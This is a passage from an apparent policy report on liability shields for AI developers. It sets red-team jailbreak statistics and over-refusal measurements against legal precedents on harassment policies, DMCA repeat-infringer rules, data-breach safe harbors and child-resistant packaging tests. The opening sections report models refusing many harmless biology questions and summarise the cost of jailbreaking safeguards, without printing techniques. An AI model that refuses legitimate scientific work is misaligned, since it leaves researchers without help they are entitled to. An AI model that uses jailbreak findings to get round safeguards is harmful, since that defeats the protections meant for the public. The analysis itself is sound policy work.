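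The last system used the least computing power and was the hardest to break, but the evidence for its robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk jailbreak. At the older filters' rate they would have found three or four, and luck could explain part of that difference. The reduction in computing power is much more certain.

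A system with a zero in the table may still have universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty program found some for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The count also depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. A jailbreak that works on six of the eight questions has a success rate of 75 percent, which would meet FAR.AI's cut-off but not Anthropic's. By FAR.AI's cut-off, the final system had one universal jailbreak. Two developers could therefore truthfully report different numbers of universal jailbreaks for equally strong safeguards.

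Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, close to a year of full-time work for one person. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost less than $900,000. If the older filters added roughly 23 percent to computing costs, as the original version did, the new system would add less than 1 percent. For a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the yearly cost of the filters would fall from $230 million to about $8 million.

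Salaries and research would add to that. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards they tested followed more than a year of work on layered defenses. A competitor can now copy some of that work from published papers and should be able to catch up for less money. In the cost model, cheaper protection made a lax shield more harmful.

### Who pays for over-refusal

*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The company explains that it includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score.

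Anthropic's final system refused one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the rate of mistaken refusals was even lower. This is a negligible burden for an ordinary user.

But the average covers millions of people who never ask about pathogens or toxins. A biologist's experience may be very different. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures the problem more directly, using 542 prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk. In October 2026, one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless biology prompts. In early November, the figure rose to about 57 percent.

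These prompts are close to the boundary, so a biologist would be refused less often in a normal day than in this test. Still, a developer could truthfully advertise an overall refusal rate of a small fraction of a percent while its model refused a large share of legitimate questions in one field. Researchers in that field would bear most of the burden of protecting everyone else.

The November jump also shows that a model's behavior can change after its release. Most of the other models SecureBio tracked were stable over the same month, but this model's test results from launch day would have been out of date. A user comparing the model before and after the jump might not have known whether Anthropic had changed the model, its filters or something else.

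### What the gaps say about liability shields

A law that protects any developer whose model refuses harmful requests would cover the developers of all four models that FAR.AI tested, although two of the models cost dozens of times more to break than the other two. The tests are strong evidence that the presence of refusals is a poor measure of how well they work.

All of these differences arose without any liability shield, among companies subject to the same ordinary negligence law in the United States, so they are not evidence that shields cause weak safeguards. Something else must have produced the differences, such as the companies' priorities, their customers or the order in which they tackled different risks.

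Fear of lawsuits alone does not explain the pattern either. Trout considered Google's parent company, Alphabet, better able to pay a very large judgment than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it had more to lose in court. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than those two companies' models. But Google's protection was strongest for biology, where a disaster might lead to the largest claims. Four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

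If other pressures explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger safeguards, a lax shield might do little damage at those companies. It could do more at a developer with weak safeguards by removing one of the remaining pressures to improve them. Better evidence would come from running the same tests before and after a state adopted a shield, and comparing developers that qualified for it with those that did not.

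### Cheap to break and dangerous are different things

None of these tests measures harm. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate the risk, because it does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. An attacker who got past the model's refusals might therefore still have failed because its instructions were wrong. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, and AISI's jailbreaks caused little loss of accuracy, so developers should not rely on lost accuracy for protection.

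How much a safeguard protects also depends on what else the attacker could use. Someone whom Claude turns away can try Grok, so a strong safeguard on one model may only send that person to a model with weaker safeguards. A developer with poor safeguards might even argue in court that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere. Strong protection on the most capable models is still valuable when no less capable model can do the same job. AISI says this buys time for governments and others to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available.

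The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains and how broadly the jailbreak works, as well as how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Software companies already rate security flaws in a similar way. Under the proposal, a $58 jailbreak that produces what is already in a chemistry textbook could rank below a $14,000 one that gives an amateur help available nowhere else.

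Estimating that gain is harder than counting successful attacks. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, who worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, examines how far current biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. A jury deciding a negligence case would need both attack counts and risk estimates, because an easily bypassed safeguard is a more serious failure when the model behind it can do more damage.

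## Workplace harassment policies: courts that credited the policy

US courts have decades of experience deciding how much legal credit to give a company for its own protective measures. Much of that experience comes from employment law, where a company accused of discrimination or harassment can point to its policies, training and complaint procedures. Researchers have studied whether these measures worked and whether judges checked.

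### What the Supreme Court required

Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990, and later sued the city over sexual harassment by her supervisors. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile work environment, but that it can raise an affirmative defense. The Court set out the same defense that day in a companion case, *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*.

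The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid the harm. According to the official summary of *Ellerth* on FindLaw, the employer has no defense if the harassment ended in a "tangible employment action," such as firing or demoting the employee.

The reasonable care standard formally requires more than having a policy. Boca Raton had a policy against harassment but had never distributed it to its beach staff, and the Court held the city liable. The standard is closest to a process test because it depends on what the employer did in practice.

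Amlong, the lawyer who argued Faragher's case, thought the defense had turned out well. Amlong's retrospective *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, written seven years after the decision, described it as a fact-intensive way of imposing liability fairly. Studies of judicial opinions in discrimination cases are less encouraging.

### What judges did with employers' policies

In *When organizations rule* (2011), the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman and four colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study which side won.

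The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policy, procedure and office. A judge counted as deferring if the judge treated a policy as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

In a 1984 case, a federal appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination against a hospital. The court pointed out that the dismissed worker had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless." It also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a staff reduction, although nobody else lost a job. By contrast, the researchers did not count a 1986 case as deference, because the court examined an employer's rule against hiring relatives and found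 that the employer had often ignored it for men.

District court judges deferred to at least one policy or procedure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

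Krieger and colleagues also estimated how each kind of treatment was related to the outcome. The last column below converts their estimates into the chance of winning at least part of a case with one policy at issue, for a plaintiff whose chance would otherwise be 50 percent.

| What the judge did | Average number of policies per opinion | Plaintiff's chance of winning something |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the policy without real scrutiny | 0.40 | 25% |
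| Examined the policy and found it adequate | 0.22 | 23% |
| Examined the policy and found it inadequate | 0.20 | 99% |

An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved. Yet when judges examined policies, they found nearly half inadequate. They may have looked hardest at the most suspicious ones, so the unexamined policies were perhaps better on average, but many probably had serious faults too.

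These figures do not prove that deference caused employers to win, because a judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the policy to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The link between deference and employer wins was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs. It was also about as strong in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, when judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favor. But the researchers could not tell which employers had actually discriminated, so some of those that benefited from deference may have deserved to win.

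The sample also contains little evidence about the *Faragher* defense itself, since the sample ends a year after the Supreme Court created that defense. Only 15 percent of the opinions involved a hostile work environment. Judges deferred even more often in cases about intentional discrimination, where no rule made policies a defense.

The defense sometimes required little of an employer's policy. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, the policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the plaintiff's alleged harasser. It did not promise to protect them from retaliation, and the plaintiff testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to complain. The court acknowledged the problem with the reporting rule but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do." One case cannot establish how often this happened,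 but it shows that a judge can recognize a flaw in a safeguard and still give the employer credit for it.

### How employers came to define compliance

Edelman's explanation is that organizations gradually shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them, a process she called legal endogeneity. In a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, Seron (2018) describes how this happened after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act prohibited discrimination at work but did not define it or specify what evidence would prove it.

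Human resources staff, lawyers, consultants and insurers told employers that they faced legal risks everywhere and recommended policies, compliance officers, training and grievance procedures as protection. As more employers adopted these measures, the measures came to look like what any responsible company would do. Judges first mentioned them, then treated them as relevant, and eventually accepted their existence as evidence of compliance. Edelman's book traces this pattern in cases up to 2014.

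Much of the effect never appears in court opinions. Seron reports that lawyers often warned employees that they were unlikely to win against a company with a well-developed internal complaint process. In experiments, people who saw a company's diversity statement rated the company as fair even when they saw data showing that it had failed to promote women and minorities.

When the Supreme Court gave legal weight to sexual harassment grievance procedures and training in 1998, most large employers had already chosen to adopt them. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) reports that by that year 95 percent of companies had grievance procedures and 74 percent had training.

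Dobbin argues in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* that what keeps such measures in place is "not evidence that they work, but evidence that they work in court." He also thinks the 1998 decisions let judges ignore widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure and "check the box." The deference rates from the 1,024 opinions stop in 1999, too early to show whether this became common among judges, although *Leopold* fits his description.

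### Whether the programs worked

Harassment is hard to measure because many victims never report it, and a good training program can increase complaints by teaching people to recognize it. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev therefore looked at how many women were in management. Women often quit after being harassed, so that number should rise if a program reduces harassment.

They surveyed 805 private employers about the programs they had adopted between 1971 and 2002 and matched the answers to the government's annual figures on each workforce. They then compared the share of managers who were women before and after each program began, controlling for the employer's other policies and for trends in its state and industry.

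Grievance procedures did not help overall. After employers introduced them, the share of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management fell at workplaces that had few women managers to begin with. Only Hispanic women gained, and only where women already held more than 37.5 percent of management jobs. Inaction and retaliation may explain these results. In earlier surveys, formal complaints rarely led an employer to move or remove the harasser, and in one survey of federal workers, 66 percent of the women who complained faced retaliation.

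Training for ordinary employees did no better and was followed by a decline in white women managers. It typically listed forbidden behavior and treated the audience as potential offenders. In laboratory studies, men already inclined to harass often scored worse after such training.

Training for managers did help. It treated managers as allies of the victims and taught them to notice trouble and step in. Where women had held few management jobs, white women's share of those jobs rose by an estimated 16 percent after the training, for example from 5 percent to 5.8 percent. The shares held by Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women rose by 14 to 16 percent, but only where women already held many management jobs. Manager training did not make grievance procedures work better.

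The indirect measure has weaknesses. If an employer introduced a grievance procedure after a scandal that was already driving women away, the procedure would look harmful. Manager training might also have failed to reduce harassment but signaled that the company wanted to promote women. Dobbin and Kalev checked the second possibility by looking at diversity training for managers, which should have sent the same signal, and did not find the same effect.

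Surveys of federal workers show a similar pattern. In 1980, when training was almost unknown, 42 percent of women said they had experienced at least one of six specific forms of harassment in the previous two years. The figure was still 42 percent in 1987, after three-quarters of federal workers had completed training, and 44 percent in 1994.

Some measures against discrimination have a better record. Krieger and colleagues cite research on federal contractors that signed compliance agreements with goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities. The agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and evaluations did little. The contractors were accountable for their hiring and promotion numbers, so the agreements resembled a performance test more than the policies judges usually credited did.

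The *Faragher* defense therefore gave a central role to grievance procedures, which have a poor record. An employer can defend itself by showing that an employee never filed a grievance, even though a reasonable employee might stay silent because she expects retaliation. A court that asked only whether the employer had a harassment program would also miss the difference between training managers and lecturing other employees.

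### Cosmetic compliance

Many other laws reduce a company's liability if it has an internal compliance program. In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that there was little evidence that these programs prevented misconduct and growing evidence that they did not. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and courts and regulators find it hard to judge how well one works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore gain legal protection without changing its behavior. Even when misconduct hurts the company, its managers may benefit from it and prefer a weak program.

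Because the law treats companies without standard programs harshly, even a company that already has an ethical culture must buy the programs its competitors have. Krawiec cites an estimate that US companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training alone, with mixed results.

Requiring a program to be "effective" does not solve the problem. The federal guidelines for sentencing companies convicted of crimes already used that word, defining an effective program as one reasonably designed, implemented and enforced so that it would generally prevent and detect crime. Failing to prevent the crime in question did not, by itself, make a program ineffective. That is fair, since no program prevents every crime, but it leaves a court to infer effectiveness mainly from the program's features.

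The best reply is that denying companies any credit could discourage them from looking for wrongdoing. Krawiec lists Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman among the scholars who favored reducing penalties for companies with compliance programs. In a 1997 article, they pointed out that a company that monitors its staff will uncover more wrongdoing, which can increase its own liability, so without some reduction in penalties it may be better off not looking. A developer that avoids red-teaming so that it has no record of its weak refusals is responding to the same incentive.

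Dobbin and Kalev later found that manager training apparently helped, which also suggests that some programs work. Krawiec did not call compliance programs inherently bad, and she accepted that most managers were probably sincere.

The reply is a persuasive argument for rewarding companies that look for problems, but it does not justify giving the same reward to a company that writes a policy and does not look. It also supports reducing a penalty only by enough to offset the risk a company takes by looking, and that reduction may be far less than full immunity.

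### How far the comparison with AI holds

A judge in an AI case would be tempted to defer for many of the same reasons. A judge can easily see a refusal or a published safety protocol but not its effect, and judges in the workplace cases deferred most when they could not observe what they had to decide. Developers could also come to define the legal standard through their own practices. The RISE Act would make this more likely, because it compares a developer's model card with those of other companies in the industry.

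AI safeguards differ from harassment policies mainly in that anyone with access to a model can attack its safeguards on demand and score the results. FAR.AI could send the same 360 harmful requests to four companies' models, but nobody can test an employer's complaint procedure by staging hundreds of incidents of harassment. Dobbin and Kalev needed three decades of data from hundreds of employers to estimate an average effect, and a jury cannot tell from their results whether a particular employer's procedure worked.

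In an AI lawsuit, an expert could try to break the same safeguards that failed the plaintiff, but only if the developer had kept the model, its filters and its settings as they were at the time of the harm. Courts in harassment cases have had no test nearly as direct.

AI safeguards also depend less than harassment policies on people's willingness to use them. A complaint procedure fails if victims are too frightened to complain or if managers ignore their complaints. A filter checks every request automatically, although staff still have to keep it switched on and respond to what it flags.

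The *Faragher* defense is narrower than some of the proposed AI shields. The employer must show that the victim also acted unreasonably, and it has no defense when a supervisor's harassment leads to a firing or demotion. Someone injured in a chemical attack had no procedure to use and could not have avoided the harm by complaining to the developer. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers regardless of the victim's conduct, and only when the harm was catastrophic. The comparison is closer when the injured person is the user. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case resembles an employer's argument that the employee did not take the help available.

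Better evidence will help only if judges use it. The court in *Leopold* credited a policy even though its defects were plain from its text, without any testing. Copyright cases about whether internet providers carried out their own policies show that judges can do better. But even a law that protected only effective safeguards could fail if courts often accepted weak ones.

The cost model gives a rough estimate of how often judges could wrongly grant immunity before refusals became cheaper than tested safeguards. Suppose the chance of paying for a harm (q) is 0.8 and the law gives full immunity only to developers with tested safeguards, which then cost $20 million a year in total. A developer with only refusals would expect to pay $34 million if judges never made a mistake. If judges wrongly granted it immunity in a third of the cases it should have lost, it would expect to pay about $23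 million, still more than tested safeguards cost. Refusals would become cheaper if the error rate rose above 44 percent, or just over a quarter if q were 0.6.

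## Copyright's repeat-infringer rule: courts that looked behind the policy

Judges in harassment cases often credited an employer's policy without examining whether it was adequate. US copyright law also offers internet companies legal protection in return for having a policy, but in several cases courts looked at what the company did with its policy and withheld the protection.

### The shield in section 512

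Congress created this liability shield in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 so that internet companies would not have to pay for every copyright infringement by their customers. The shield, Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, covers companies that transmit data, keep temporary copies of it, store users' files or link to other sites. A company that qualifies owes no damages, but a court can still order it to take limited steps, such as closing a particular subscriber's account.

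To qualify for the liability shield, a company must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and it must tell its customers about the policy. A rule that required only adoption would be a presence test, but this one is a process test because it also requires implementation. The company does not have to show that infringement fell, as it would under a performance test. It also does not have to look for infringement and can wait for copyright owners to complain.

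The statute does not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances," so companies write much of the standard that courts later apply to them. AI developers would have done the same under Illinois Senate Bill 3444.

### What Cox wrote and what it did

In November 2014, the music publisher BMG sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 4.5 million subscribers. BMG alleged that Cox's customers were illegally sharing its songs through BitTorrent, which lets users' computers exchange files directly. Cox claimed the shield. The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), a federal appeals decision, describes how Cox responded as complaints about a subscriber accumulated:

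| Complaint | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | Warning email |
| 8th and 9th | Only a warning page loads until the subscriber clicks to acknowledge it |
| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the subscriber calls a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the subscriber speaks to a specialized technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and Cox considers termination for the first time |

Cox counted no more than one complaint per subscriber per day, limited how many it processed each day from each copyright owner, and reset each subscriber's count every six months. It never terminated anyone automatically. It also deleted millions of complaints from BMG's agent, Rightscorp, without reading them, because they invited subscribers to settle for $20 or $30.

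Cox's internal emails showed that it did not follow even this lenient procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia quoted them at length in its 2015 ruling on the shield, *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Enterprises, Inc*. In 2009 Jason Zabek, who managed the team that handled abuse of Cox's network, told staff that they could reactivate customers after terminating them for copyright infringement, and then restart the count of complaints. Zabek called this an "unwritten semi-policy" and later shortened it to "DMCA = reactivate." Cox did not extend this leniency to spammers and hackers, who could damage its own network.

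Zabek apparently believed that a brief termination satisfied the law. He explained in an email that Cox would then have met its obligation and could start over, which would let it "collect a few extra weeks of payments."

In the fall of 2012, Cox began keeping terminated customers offline for six months, but the number it terminated fell from an average of 15.5 a month to 0.8. By the trial court's count, Cox terminated 22 customers between September 2012 and the lawsuit, and 17 of them had also paid late or used too much bandwidth. In the same period, it issued about 711,000 warnings and suspensions. When one customer drew another complaint after a final warning, a manager noted that the customer paid more than $400 a month and ordered a suspension "one LAST time."

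The revenue at stake seems small. Even if every terminated customer had paid $400 a month, cutting off 15.5 customers a month, each for six months, would have cost Cox about $450,000 a year. Honest enforcement would have cost more, because Cox would have terminated more customers and some would never have come back. Still, a jury later ordered Cox to pay BMG $25 million. Cox's managers may have thought it unlikely that anyone would check how they enforced the policy.

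### Why the court withheld the shield

The Fourth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that Cox had no right to the shield. It gave "repeat infringer" its ordinary meaning, which is anyone who infringes a copyright more than once. Cox had argued that the term covered only people whom courts had held liable for infringement more than once. Under that reading, Cox would hardly ever have had to terminate anyone's account.

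Cox also described the emails about particular customers as four "occasional lapses." But it could point to at most four genuine terminations for infringement in the same period, and to no customer it had terminated after a final warning. It also could not produce any criteria its staff had used to decide when circumstances were appropriate for termination. These gaps hurt Cox because it had the burden of proving that it qualified.

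Because the statute required Cox to have "implemented" a policy as well as adopted one, the court had to examine what Cox's staff did. It concluded that their failure to follow the policy left Cox "essentially with no policy." If the statute had required only adoption, Cox could have submitted its written procedure, and the emails would not have mattered.

Other appeals courts had reasoned similarly. The decision cites cases about a provider that let complaints go unheeded and a file-sharing service that had made itself unable to prevent infringement, neither of which had reasonably implemented a policy. Courts could take the same view of an AI developer that avoids red-teaming its model because it does not want to learn how weak the refusals are. But these cases were selected, unlike the random sample of employment opinions, so they do not show how often judges look behind a copyright policy.

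Losing the shield did not automatically make Cox liable. The Fourth Circuit also threw out the $25 million verdict and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had told jurors they could find Cox liable if it merely should have known about the infringement.

### How the evidence came out

Copyright owners could read Cox's rule against infringement, but they could not see the reactivations. BMG obtained the emails through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence before a trial, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia called "extensive and contentious." The court ruled on the shield in December 2015, six years after Zabek's first email. By then the infringement had already happened, and nobody had tested the policy in advance.

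The trial court awarded BMG more than $8 million in legal fees, which covered a two-week trial as well as the dispute over the shield. The appeals court later vacated the award along with the verdict. A music publisher can afford such fees, but a family suing over a chatbot would probably need lawyers willing to finance the case.

BMG also benefited from the candor of Cox's staff. The trial judge wrote that the termination figures alone would not have justified denying Cox the shield before trial. It took the staff's emails about specific customers to justify that. A company that behaved the same way but wrote less down might have persuaded a jury that it had enforced its policy reasonably.

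A legislature could make an AI shield depend less on such luck by requiring developers to log which accounts they flag, what they do about them and which ones they restore. An independent auditor, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, could check the log every year without waiting for a lawsuit. Companies may also behave differently when they know someone will look. In the three months after BMG sued, Cox's terminations rose to 11.6 a month, though the company may simply have been preparing for trial.

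### Cox v. Sony and the shrinking of liability

Sony Music Entertainment and other copyright owners sued Cox separately over 163,148 complaints they had sent it in about two years. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but Cox eventually won the case without the shield, which the BMG decision had already ruled out for that period.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. Seven joined an opinion that narrowed this kind of liability to providers that actively encouraged infringement or whose service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular accounts that the provider knows are infringing is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly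 rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a provider could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

The majority cited Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that Cox had not encouraged infringement, even though the same measures had been too weak to earn it the liability shield. These measures probably did not change the result, because Sony had no proof that Cox promoted infringement.

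Sony had objected that this reading would make the shield pointless. The majority replied that the DMCA only adds defenses and does not make anyone liable. The statute also provides that failing to qualify for the shield must not count against a company's other defenses.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because it did not know which people were using the accounts to infringe. But she thought the majority had made the shield obsolete. She wrote that Cox was now free to abandon its policy, and that a provider could knowingly sell a connection to someone whom a competitor had cut off because of years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded that the shield would do nothing under such a rule. It also would not help the few providers that could still be liable, since a company that promotes infringement or designs its service for infringement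 could hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against it.

Sotomayor's criticism is convincing for companies that only provide internet access. Congress's condition lost most of its force for them, although its wording did not change, because they have little reason to terminate paying customers in return for protection from lawsuits they would win anyway. Websites that store users' files may face other copyright claims and still want protection.

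The same could happen to an AI shield. In the cost model, a developer that was unlikely to have to pay for harm did not build tested safeguards, even when the performance test was well designed. If a state first limited lawsuits to cases of recklessness and then offered immunity to developers whose safeguards had withstood expert attacks, many developers would see little liability left to avoid and would skip the tests. A legislature that wants to use a shield as a reward therefore has to keep the underlying liability substantial.

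*Cox v. Sony* concerns copyright, so it does not directly affect negligence claims over injuries. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the decision to make it generally harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. Developers may therefore have less legal reason to stop users from making infringing copies, although they could still be liable for their own infringement.

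### Defenses for companies that suffer data breaches

Several laws offer similar credit to companies that hackers have attacked. These laws are closer to the AI cases because the company's protection has to withstand someone trying to get past it.

Ohio passed the first such state law in 2018, and according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel it became a model for others. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defense to tort claims alleging that its failure to use reasonable security caused a data breach. To qualify, the business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

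In the data-security law, the words "comply with" serve the same purpose as "implemented" in the copyright statute. A business that wrote an excellent program but ignored it would not qualify for the defense. The program must also be designed to prevent unauthorized access, but the data-security law sets no test for whether it does. A business could follow its program exactly, lose a million customers' records to an ordinary attack and still have a complete defense.

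Even conformity may be hard to prove. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. That could help plaintiffs, because a business without a certificate may have to disclose its records to prove what it did. But judges would also have to assess a technical program without an outside examiner's findings, so they may defer to the company, as they did in employment cases.

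The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116-321* (2021) gives health-care companies and their contractors a more limited benefit. The Department of Health and Human Services must consider whether a company had used recognized security practices for at least the previous 12 months. If so, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften a settlement. The law does not block private lawsuits, and the department may not increase a fine because a company lacked these practices.

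The 12-month rule is a useful refinement because it prevents a company from earning credit by adopting good practices just after a breach. A similar rule for AI would close the gap in SB 3444 that let developers abandon their safety protocols after release. Regulators can also give only partial federal credit to a company whose practices looked weak.

No study seems to have measured whether the Ohio or the federal law reduced breaches. The effect of Ohio's law would be hard to isolate, because it applies only to tort claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts. A national company could still face lawsuits elsewhere and might not change its security for one state. Businesses that follow a recognized framework may also have had better security to begin with.

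The closest evidence concerns the laws every state adopted between 2003 and 2018 requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) estimated the laws' effects by using differences in when states adopted them, and found no systemic evidence that breaches fell. These laws offer no shield, so the result is weak evidence of whether Ohio's defense works. It is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone makes companies improve their security, which is what supporters of AI transparency reports might hope.

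### What a process test catches and misses

A process test is good at detecting a policy that nobody follows. The closest AI equivalent to Cox would be a developer that promises to ban users who repeatedly seek help with weapons, but quietly restores the accounts of those who pay the most. That developer would be protected under a presence test, but not under a process test if somebody obtained the account records.

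It is much worse at catching a policy that a company follows faithfully but that does not work. Suppose Cox had terminated every subscriber at the thirteenth complaint. Because the count reset every six months, a subscriber could still have drawn 12 complaints in each half of the year and kept the account indefinitely. Cox also counted only one complaint a day, so each of the 12 could have represented dozens of songs.

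It is unclear whether that policy would have qualified for the shield. *Fourth Circuit Orders New Trial in BMG v Cox Copyright Case*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the appeals court never questioned whether the 13 steps were sufficient. The court wanted to give providers flexibility, and Cox's failure to follow the steps was enough to decide the case. The word "reasonably" might let a future court reject a policy this lenient, but the statute gives no figure, so the judge would have to decide how many complaints are too many.

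AI safeguards have this second problem more often. Because a filter runs automatically, a weak one can operate exactly as its developer promised. Grok 4.5 would have passed a process test that required developers to keep their refusals switched on, even though FAR.AI broke its safeguards cheaply.

A company can also fail a process test when its measures work. In the Sony case, Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement it identified, even though it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. If that is right, Cox reduced infringement substantially while ignoring the step the statute required, and it might have qualified for the shield under a performance test.

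The 98 percent figure needs a comparison group, though, to show what the warnings achieved. Cox took no action on first complaints because many subscribers never drew a second, so some of the infringement would have stopped without any warning. Other subscribers may have found ways to avoid detection. Cox could have sent warnings to a random half of the subscribers who drew a second complaint and compared how often each half drew a third. It had no reason under Section 512 to do this, since the result would not have affected whether it qualified for the safe harbor.

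## Child-resistant packaging: a pass mark set by testing with children

If Cox had followed its 13 steps exactly, it might have kept its liability shield even if its customers had kept sharing just as much music. US law on packaging for dangerous household products avoids that problem by requiring a test of the result. A medicine bottle passes only if enough young children try to open it and fail.

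The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 lets a federal agency, now the Consumer Product Safety Commission, require "special packaging" for products that could poison a child. These include aspirin, most oral prescription drugs, turpentine and lighter fuel. The law, reproduced with its later amendments in the commission's *Poison Prevention Packaging Act* (2008), says this packaging must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults to use properly. It doesn't have to keep out every child. The commission cannot prescribe particular designs, so manufacturers can use any design that meets the standard.

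Manufacturers must comply with the packaging law, whereas an AI developer could forgo a liability shield and defend any lawsuits without it. The law's record is therefore better evidence of whether a performance test can work than of whether companies would choose to take one in return for legal protection.

### How the test works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* describes the procedure, including the words the tester must use. The tester sits with two children, aged 42 to 51 months, in a familiar place such as their nursery school and asks each to open an identical package. The children have five minutes, and they can bang the package on the floor, pry at it, watch each other and talk about what they are doing. The tester may not call it a game or offer a reward.

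If either child has not opened the package by then, the tester opens another one in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester also tells them they can use their teeth, unless both have already tried. The children then get another five minutes.

To pass, a package must keep out at least 85 percent of the children during the first five minutes, before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent over the full ten. A child who opens the package before the demonstration therefore counts against both limits.

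The commission does not always need 200 children. Testers start with 50 and add more only if the result is unclear:

| Children tested so far | Passes if no more than this many open it in 5 minutes | And no more than this many in 10 minutes | Fails if this many open it in 5 minutes | Or this many in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| 150 | 18 | 25 | 26 | 35 |
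| 200 | 30 | 40 | 31 | 41 |

The limits are stricter for small groups because luck affects their results more. A package that 15 percent of all children could open within five minutes would have about a 5 percent chance of meeting the first-round limit with 50 children.

Blister packs have a different definition of failure and only have to meet the 80 percent mark. A child defeats a pack by reaching enough pills to seriously harm a 25-pound child, or more than eight, whichever number is lower.

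Most packages must also pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Each adult works alone from the printed instructions and has five minutes to open and close the package, then one minute to do it again with an identical one. At least 90 of the 100 must succeed both times. People who cannot manage ordinary caps do not count toward the 100.

### Why the test has these parts

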